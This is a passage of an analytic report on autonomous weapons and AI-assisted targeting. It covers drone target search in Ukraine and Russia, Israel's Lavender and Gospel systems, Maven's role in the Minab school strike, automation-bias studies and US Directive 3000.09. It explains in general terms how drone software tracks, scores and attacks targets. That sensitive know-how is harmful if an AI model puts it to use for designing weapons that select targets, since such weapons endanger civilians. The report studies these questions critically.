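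Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. While the video still works, the pilot finds a vehicle and marks it, usually by placing a box around it on the screen. Software on the drone then searches each new camera frame for the same pattern, measures how far it is from the centre and steers to bring it back. This tracking and steering needs no radio link. If smoke briefly hides the vehicle, the software tries to find it again, which engineers call reacquisition. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a system that compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly toward a match. He says it does not understand the situation as an operator would.

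*Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 essay by the weapons technology specialist McAuliffe, describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and went on to hit a Russian tank. A person had selected the tank, so the drone was semi-autonomous.

When a drone searches for its own target, its crew gives it only an area and the kinds of target to attack, such as trucks or soldiers. The software scores how closely each object on camera matches those kinds, and the drone attacks if a score is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more harmless objects.

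The two kinds of drone also tend to fail differently. A drone that loses the marked tank it was tracking will often hit the ground, although it may lock on to something similar nearby. If a searching drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, it attacks people whom nobody on the launching side has looked at. Both kinds may carry the same camera and processor and differ only in their software or a setting.

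In some cases it is unclear whether the operator or the drone selected the target. One expert told UNN that an operator can steer a drone to the area of a known target, and that if the link then fails, the drone starts to search for and identify the target by itself. If the target is a truck, the operator selected it if the drone hits the truck the operator saw, but the drone selected it if it hits a similar one. Someone who saw only the explosion could not tell which had happened.

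### What makers and ministers claim

Most official figures for Ukraine don't measure how often drones select their own targets. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas (2026) attributes the figure in the title to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. It covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology accelerator, Brave1, count ten times as many AI-guided strikes in 2026 as before, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry also described large trials in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, "detect and acquire" a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. However, the starting number may have been very small, and "AI-guided" would cover a drone that follows a target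 marked by its pilot as well as one that finds the vehicle itself. McAuliffe knows of no reliable totals but cites reports that such systems are a small percentage of the millions of drones that both sides have used.

McAuliffe describes one Ukrainian package that guides a drone through the final 500 metres of its flight, and more advanced versions that their makers advertise as fully autonomous. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software for groups of drones. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, an operator sets a zone in which the swarm looks for enemy positions. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones and has tested it with 25, but a typical mission uses three, one to scout and two to drop bombs. The operator's interface includes a step for authorising force, which could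 mean approving a whole mission or approving each bomb. A person would be in the loop for every target only if each bomb needed approval.

Fedorov has gone further than most officials. According to McAuliffe, he claimed that Ukraine struck Crimea with a drone that could select targets without contact with a pilot, and that Ukraine does not yet mass-produce it. To show that the drone used this ability, Ukraine would have to publish evidence of a strike in which no person had marked the target beforehand. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) also describes an ability, reporting that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the pilot.

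The claims are easier to believe when the target is another drone. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* links to a report that Ukrainian interceptors have begun shooting down Russian Shahed attack drones autonomously. A Shahed stands out against the sky and carries no crew, so the task is similar to that of a ship's gun. The article also mentions 2023 reports of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked vehicles without human help. If those reports were right, drones were selecting military targets on the ground before the test described below, though nobody reported that they had attacked infantry.

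### The "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar

The most specific claim of an autonomous killing appeared in a New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes on 10 June 2026. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice that repeats the article's headline, describes the source as a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry.

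By his account, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in the Donetsk region. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video to watch. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the targets included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

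If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous under all the definitions discussed earlier, and they killed people. McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected targets, because reports describe them as pre-programmed. This objection works only if the program contained the positions of particular targets, because a person who programs a route and a search area has not selected a soldier to attack. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, describes the arrangement as sending drones into a "geofenced kill zone". The selection would have been crude, since a drone that attacks everything it recognises cannot spare a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

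The evidence for this story is weak. Kokhanovskyy did not see the test, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, and he has not named the unit. The Slovenian article *Potrjeno* (2026) reports that the drones did not come from Aero Center. Tom's Hardware calls him a technology supplier, and PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* credits him with first-hand knowledge of the project. He may therefore have known the software and the people who used it, but he learned the result from others.

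The claim that the autonomous drones killed anyone is an inference. *Potrjeno* explains that the Ukrainians credited them with the deaths because the scene looked much like other places where ordinary Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers. But ordinary drones could have caused these deaths too, and that part of the front was full of piloted drones, artillery and mines. To rule these out, someone would need pictures of the same spot shortly before the test and a record of everything else that was fired into the area.

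The date is also uncertain. Two years before June 2026 would be mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy said the test took place during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack or been wrong about the year.

Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine officially maintains that it fields no such weapons. Ukrainian officials at the London event said their rules prohibit AI in the final stage of an attack on people. An official denial would therefore prove little, but a confirmation would be strong evidence because it would embarrass the government.

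News reports often made the claim sound firmer than it was. The accounts below all trace back to one man's interview. Two days after it, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, though it added "if true". That report changed "a couple of soldiers" to exactly two, and dev.ua's changed it to several. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the test the first confirmed case of its kind.

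Later commentary has also made it less clear what the software did. The flight instructor Roman Svitan says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that "Terminator" is a program that takes over when a drone loses its link. Kokhanovskyy described drones that never had a link and that switched modes on arrival. Svitan's version is closer to a backup for terminal guidance, and he did not claim to have witnessed the test.

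Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used the system more widely, and dev.ua reports that he blamed existing restrictions. An academic interviewed by New Scientist concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people in the loop. The unit's own results would help to decide between these explanations. If ten drones destroyed one truck and killed two men, a commander might reasonably have preferred ten pilots. But Kokhanovskyy did not say how many of the ten hit anything.

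The unit that ran the test could settle most of this. Its mission order would show the date and the search area, the software would show whether a search mode existed, and the video from the later flights would show what the drones had hit. Testimony from a named soldier who took part would also be considerably better than the present evidence.

### Russian drones

Russia's Lancet is a loitering munition with a camera in its nose, and Russian sources say it has an autonomous mode that locks on to targets. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research group that follows the war from open sources, this mode reportedly had faults in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment.

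Such footage does not show whether an operator or software selected the vehicle. A box around a tank shows that software is tracking it, but either could have placed the box. Someone also received the video, so the link was probably working for most of the flight and an operator could have been watching.

The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides struggled to deploy machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. These drones unwind a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so the pilot keeps control despite jamming. The switch suggests that commanders did not yet trust the software to finish attacks. Russian experts said in 2025 that a drone called the Tyuvik flies by stored maps and image recognition. A drone can use these to reach a place that a person has chosen, so the experts' description is not a claim that the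 Tyuvik selects targets.

The best physical evidence concerns another Russian drone, the V2U. McAuliffe calls it fully autonomous and says Russia fielded it in early 2025. Ukrainian specialists who took apart recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer that ran AI software. Versions from late 2025 had no communications hardware, so no operator could have controlled them after launch.

That finding rules out a human on the loop, but a person may still have chosen the target. A cruise missile can fly without a radio link and compare the ground below it with a stored picture of a building that someone chose days before. A V2U without a radio could work the same way, or it could roam over an area and attack any truck it recognises. McAuliffe concludes that it can select its own targets. To check this, outsiders would need to examine the software and see whether it holds pictures of one place or a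 general model for recognising vehicles.

Russia has also fitted some of its Geran drones, which derive from Iran's Shahed-136, with seekers that steer the last part of the flight after a person has selected the target. In July 2026, according to McAuliffe, a Russian drone with partial autonomy killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had picked the general area, and software selected the final strike point. If the software chose the station from among other objects in that area, a machine selected the target of a fatal strike, and "partial autonomy" is too mild a description. If the operators had already chosen the station and the software only decided where to hit it, the software provided only terminal guidance. The case deserves more attention than it has had, because the strike happened in a city where investigators could collect both wreckage and witness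 accounts.

### What wreckage can and cannot show

When a pilot flies a drone, the ground station can record the video and commands. A drone without a data link sends no data back, so an attack may leave no operator log or video, according to Small Wars Journal. Data stored on board is close to the warhead and may be destroyed when it explodes. The record of why the software chose one object over another may have existed only in working memory, which is lost when the power fails.

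Investigators can still learn something from the remains, especially when a drone crashes without exploding:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and AI processor | The drone could analyse images in flight | Whether it did so to navigate, to follow a marked target or to search for one |
| No radio or antenna | Nobody could steer it or call it back | Whether a person chose the target before launch |
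| Readable software and stored images | Which objects it could recognise, and whether it had a search mode | Whether that mode was on during this flight |
| Video from another drone | What it hit, and when | Who or what selected the target |
| The launching unit's records | What the crew approved, and for which area | Whether the drone did as instructed |

The side that launched the drone usually holds the last two kinds of evidence, while its enemy holds the wreckage. Each side also has reasons to slant its account. An army under attack may call a drone autonomous to make its enemy look reckless, and the army that launched it may insist that a person was in control. In the Vincennes case, investigators could compare the crew's memories with Aegis's recorded data. To make the same comparison for a drone, they would need a crash-resistant recorder or a log that nobody could alter afterwards.

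The public footage is also a skewed sample. Armies publish video from drones that sent video back, which a person could watch and often steer. A drone that finds and attacks targets on its own in radio silence sends back no video, so there is no footage unless another drone films it. The thousands of published strikes with a pilot in control therefore provide little evidence of how often drones have attacked without one.

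## What is publicly known about AI that proposes targets for people to approve?

Much of the AI that armies use for targeting only proposes targets, and an officer approves or rejects them. The best-known examples are the US military's Maven Smart System and two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender. Both governments say that people make the decisions, but neither has published how long those people take or how often they reject a proposal. Most of the available figures come from unnamed officers and officials.

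### How software builds a target list

Targeting software starts with more material than any staff could read, including satellite and drone images, radar tracks, intercepted calls, phone records and informants' reports. It groups this material by place or person, so an analyst who opens a building's record finds everything the connected databases hold about it. If someone has written a warning in a database that engineers have not connected, the analyst will not see it.

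The software then classifies its data. An image-recognition model labels objects such as trucks or missile launchers. A model that rates people scores how closely each person's data resembles that of known fighters. Anyone who scores above a set threshold becomes a proposed target, so officers can lengthen the list by lowering the threshold without learning anything new about the people on it. The software may also rank the proposals and match each one with a weapon.

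The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, says the software picks out objects of interest and people decide what to do about them. Palantir's Maven Smart System now does much more. Staff can plan a whole strike in it, and it can suggest and rank targets and help work out the fuel and munitions, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

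The US military does not publish Maven's current error rate. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a text on the website of Argentina's defence university, cites specialists who say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are from 2024 or earlier and concern recognising objects in images, so they are a poor guide to how well the 2026 version proposes targets.

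People can stop a strike at several points. The US military calls a fixed site chosen in advance a deliberate target. Albergotti describes a list of these targets that US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, has compiled over decades and that military lawyers check. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images. AI plays a larger part in finding targets that are unknown or moving, and reviewers usually have less time to check them.

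### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, while Lavender rates people. The Conversation summarises reports that a third tool, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when a person marked by Lavender returns home, often to their family.

Israel has discussed the Gospel fairly openly. In November 2023 the military's website described it as a system that uses AI to recommend targets quickly, and said the aim was for its recommendations to fully match what a human analyst would identify. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, whereas people had once produced 50 a year. Those figures measure how many targets were produced, not how accurate they were.

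The public knows about Lavender mainly from one article, *‘Lavender’*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 (+972 Magazine, 2024). He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They also said that in the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and the army relied on it almost completely.

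The officers also said the army came to trust Lavender about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked several hundred people it had marked and judged it right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted by Longreads (2024), said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". An officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

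The 10 percent error rate depends on what the army counted as an error. According to *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the people wrongly marked included some with only a loose connection to an armed group and some with none. One source said Lavender's training examples included civil defence workers. A model trained on such examples will tend to give other civil defence workers high scores, and staff who used the same loose definition of an operative would have counted those results as correct. Applied to 37,000 people, a 10 percent rate would mean 3,700 mistakes, but only if the sample was typical and the threshold stayed the same. B. said the number of people marked kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative.

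The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. An opinion column in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarises the military's position as saying that the computer's output is only advisory.

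The military and the officers could be describing the same software, since a database that cross-references records can also rank people. But they contradict each other about how officers used it. The military says analysts had to examine each target, while the officers say the army dropped any requirement to do so thoroughly.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) refers to its own research on four Israeli digital tools in Gaza: the three above and one that tracks evacuations through mobile-phone data. That research found that the tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which increases the risk to civilians. But the paper cites +972 for the 20-second reviews, so it does not independently confirm them. +972 also shared its accounts with the *Guardian* (Fortune, 2024), so the *Guardian*'s coverage drew on the same officers.

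| Reported figure | Who gave it | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets a day in 2021 | Kochavi, by name | The military's target lists from that war |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Unnamed officers | Lavender's output, with dates and thresholds |
| About 20 seconds per review | One unnamed officer, on their own practice | Time stamps from the approval process |
| About 10 percent wrongly marked | Unnamed officers, citing an army check | The sample, and the definition of an error |

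### What 20 seconds allows

A reviewer can review 180 targets an hour at 20 seconds each, or 6 an hour at ten minutes each. Reviewing 37,000 people once would take about 206 hours of work at the faster rate and 6,167 hours at the slower one. A team of 21 people working eight-hour shifts could finish the ten-minute reviews in about 37 days. An army at war may not want to wait that long, but it could add reviewers.

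The content of the review matters more than its length. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 men, 100 of whom have no link to any armed group. A reviewer who checks only that each target is male will approve all 100, whether the check takes 20 seconds or an hour. The same reviewer would catch a different kind of mistake, such as the system confusing a man's phone with his wife's.

ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds would allow 720 decisions an hour, four times the rate the Israeli officer described. The proposal concerns weapons in combat, where seconds can matter more than they do when approving a list of targets prepared in advance. Even so, a minimum time does little unless the rule also specifies what the person must check.

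### AI in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon reported 13,000 in the first weeks, according to the Russian news site 72news, which cites *The Atlantic*. Neither total shows how many targets software had proposed. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the first 1,000 would have taken 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift.

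The US military has confirmed that it used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said in March that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

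Details of the tools come mostly from press reports. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions, and adds that Pentagon figures show a surge in Maven's use. The Decoder writes that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Claude's part in the war attracted particular attention because its maker was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

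False information produced with AI can also mislead a military before anyone draws up a target list. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated during the war, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military began planning a response. According to the article's unnamed sources, the report was false and someone had used AI to produce it. An officer with plenty of time to review an attack could still wrongly approve it on the basis of such a report.

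### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the military compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

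Counts of the dead differ:

- A UN fact-finding mission cites the Minab prosecutor's count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the same number of pupils, along with 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker.
- The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
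- The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175 dead in March.
- Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper linked the destruction to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. By late November the Pentagon had not published its own conclusions, so the account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

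Those officials describe a chain of human failures. The main targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault then shortened the time for final checks, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored them for "expediency".

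According to Bloomberg's sources, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". One source said that Palantir built tools after the attack to recheck the intelligence behind targets and find mistakes that human reviewers might have missed.

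The two sets of sources are hard to reconcile. If CNN's warnings appeared in Maven, the software flagged the old intelligence and people overrode the warnings, so "over-reliance on AI" poorly describes the failure. If they appeared in another program, staff may have ignored them because Maven raised none. The platform's logs would show which happened.

The claim that AI picked the school is much weaker. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg found that Maven recommended the site, but Hindustan Times' summary of Bloomberg's investigation mentions no such recommendation. The New Indian Express concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive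 part in selecting the target. Even if Maven recommended the site, it may only have ranked an entry that people had put in the database years earlier.

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed people alone. They spoke in March, before Bloomberg's account of the investigation, and described both how the US normally selects such targets and what they knew of this strike. Later reports agree with them on the central point, that analysts failed to correct the site's classification. Their account is less convincing as a general defence of the software, because staff can make a human mistake worse by trusting a program to catch it.

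The target's file could settle most of this. It should contain the date of the last image anyone reviewed, any warnings, and the names of the people who dismissed them. Maven's logs should show whether it suggested the site, ranked it or only displayed it. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished. The provision would not make the report public. In June, senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

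### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The Centcom personnel who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence would have made the second kind of error.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simple flight simulation while watching a set of gauges. The gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention, and it was usually but not always right. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases.

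Professional experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers both gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers fell to about 20 percent and the very experienced ones to about 45 percent. The radiologists were not deciding whether to kill anyone, but their task resembles that of an analyst who reads satellite images labeled by software.

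Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to that decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). In two experiments with 558 participants in total, people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The images were ambiguous enough that asking for help was reasonable, but participants were mistaken to trust an adviser that had shown no sign of being reliable.

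People do not always defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training that goes beyond a brief introduction might therefore reduce the bias.

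None of these experiments involved officers reviewing a real target list, so their percentages cannot be applied to Gaza or Iran. An officer may take more care than a student because lives are at stake, or less because superiors want more targets. The closest evidence from the field comes from the Patriot investigations, which found that crews trusted the software too readily.

Albergotti argues that AI could also have prevented the Minab strike. Software can compare years of satellite images and search the internet for every site on a list, which a hurried staff can't do, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The technology does seem capable of this, but it would have helped only if someone had given it current images, asked it to check this site and acted on the result. If CNN's sources are correct, the military already had a simpler warning and ignored it. A rule that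 no one may strike a target until a named person has resolved every warning would probably do more to prevent such strikes than a better image model.

### When approval becomes machine selection

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If a person relies only on the machine's proposal, they would approve a wrong target as readily as a right one. In practice the software then selects the target, even though the attack still meets the formal definition of human selection.

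Lavender, as the unnamed officers describe it, comes very close to this. Checking that a target was male could rule out some proposals, but it could not show whether a man belonged to an armed group, which was the reason for attacking him. If the military's account is right and analysts independently examined each target, Lavender was an ordinary research tool. On present evidence, the Minab strike does not fit the description, because people appear to have classified the site as a target long before Maven handled it.

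A shortage of time does not excuse a weak review. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse neglecting its legal duty to take precautions. Its *Iran* (2026) applies this duty to the strike on the school in Minab and concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument about time pressure is strongest for targets chosen in advance, such as the school, because the attacker decides when to strike.

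Rejection rates would be the most useful record. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 10, they approve at least 90 wrong targets. A low rejection rate means little by itself, though, because reviewers would also have few reasons to reject proposals from a very accurate system. An army could test its reviewers by planting proposals it knows to be wrong, with safeguards against anyone acting on them, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Logs of which images and documents each reviewer opened, and for how long, would show whether the reviewer had looked at any evidence beyond the proposal itself.

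## What do published military rules allow, and what is withheld?

The United States has published detailed rules on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve some of these weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them, but the Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have been through that process. The public also cannot read the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026, and there is no public sign of an updated directive that was due in September.

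### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main rule in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States described "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

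The rule does not specify when someone must exercise judgment or what they must know about a target. An operator who approves every shot exercises judgment over the use of force. A commander also exercises judgment by activating a weapon knowing what it will look for and who else is likely to be nearby, even if nobody sees the targets before it strikes. Many campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", but states have not agreed on what would make control meaningful.

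The directive's other requirements are more concrete. The armed services must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to them, and certify that operators have had suitable training. The controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Designers must minimise failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but the directive sets no maximum error rate.

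Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the revised text came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also said it was not a major policy change. Human Rights Watch agreed that the revision had not radically changed the 2012 policy, but it considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the revision could make these weapons easier to develop.

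Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense liked the revision for much the same reason. It added a flow chart and a working group that could answer officials' questions, without imposing major new limits. Both assessments are plausible. A clear route to approval can stop a careless project. It can also encourage officials who would otherwise avoid autonomous weapons because they think the policy bans them.

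### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs special approval from senior officials unless the Pentagon intends to use it only in ways that the directive exempts. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if the Pentagon does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or installations with people in them, from attacks that come very fast or in large numbers
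- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as radio energy that stalls an engine.

The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only weapons that select and attack "materiel", meaning equipment, not people. The table shows how the rules would apply to the kinds of weapons and software described earlier if the US military were buying each one today.

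| Case | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Phalanx-type gun on a crewed warship | No | It is supervised and defensive, and it fires at materiel |
| A drone that steers itself to a tank its operator marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with a search mode that the Pentagon intends to use | Yes | It can select its own targets |
| A supervised gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | Yes | People are not materiel |
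| A Harpy-type weapon that hunts radars | Yes | It attacks rather than defends, and nobody supervises it |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Not covered | It is not a weapon system |

The limit to materiel prevents an exempt weapon from selecting a soldier on foot, but it does not prevent one from killing a pilot, because a crewed aircraft is also materiel. The two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 would both have counted.

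The same gun may need approval for one use and not for another. If the Marines let a supervised Bullfrog fire automatically at drones attacking their vehicles, the exemption for defensive weapons would probably apply. If they wanted it to fire automatically at people on the ground, they would need senior approval first. The directive also forbids field commanders to modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, without that approval. As written, the rule bars a unit from switching on a drone's unused search mode without approval, even if its pilots keep losing their links.

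The directive does not cover cyber weapons, even autonomous ones. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that the 2012 version had probably excluded them too, that other policies governed them, and that the Pentagon saw no need to add them.

### Two reviews and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior approval must get it twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials carry out the first review: the Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. For the second review, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. All three reviewers must approve each time.

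The first review comes fairly late, just before formal development. For major programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular product. For others, it starts after a preliminary design review. A laboratory can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype before the senior officials consider it. Sending that prototype to a war would require the second review, because the directive counts a prototype in operational use as fielded.

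At the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow for human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that the developers have a plan for testing it. They also need a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated much of this in tests. The officials also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or its data that could cause failures.

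The Pentagon's rules require a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures become "substantially" different, but they do not define "substantially". This matters for software that learns from examples, because engineers may retrain it every few weeks as the enemy changes its camouflage or vehicles. Reviewing the weapon after every retraining would mean it was always out of date, but without any new reviews the Pentagon might field a weapon that behaved very differently from the one its officials had approved.

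The service that owns a weapon also has considerable influence over whether senior officials review it. If a service or agency asks, the working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval. Under the directive, the acquisition chief must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt. These records would show how broadly the services interpret the exemptions, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish them.

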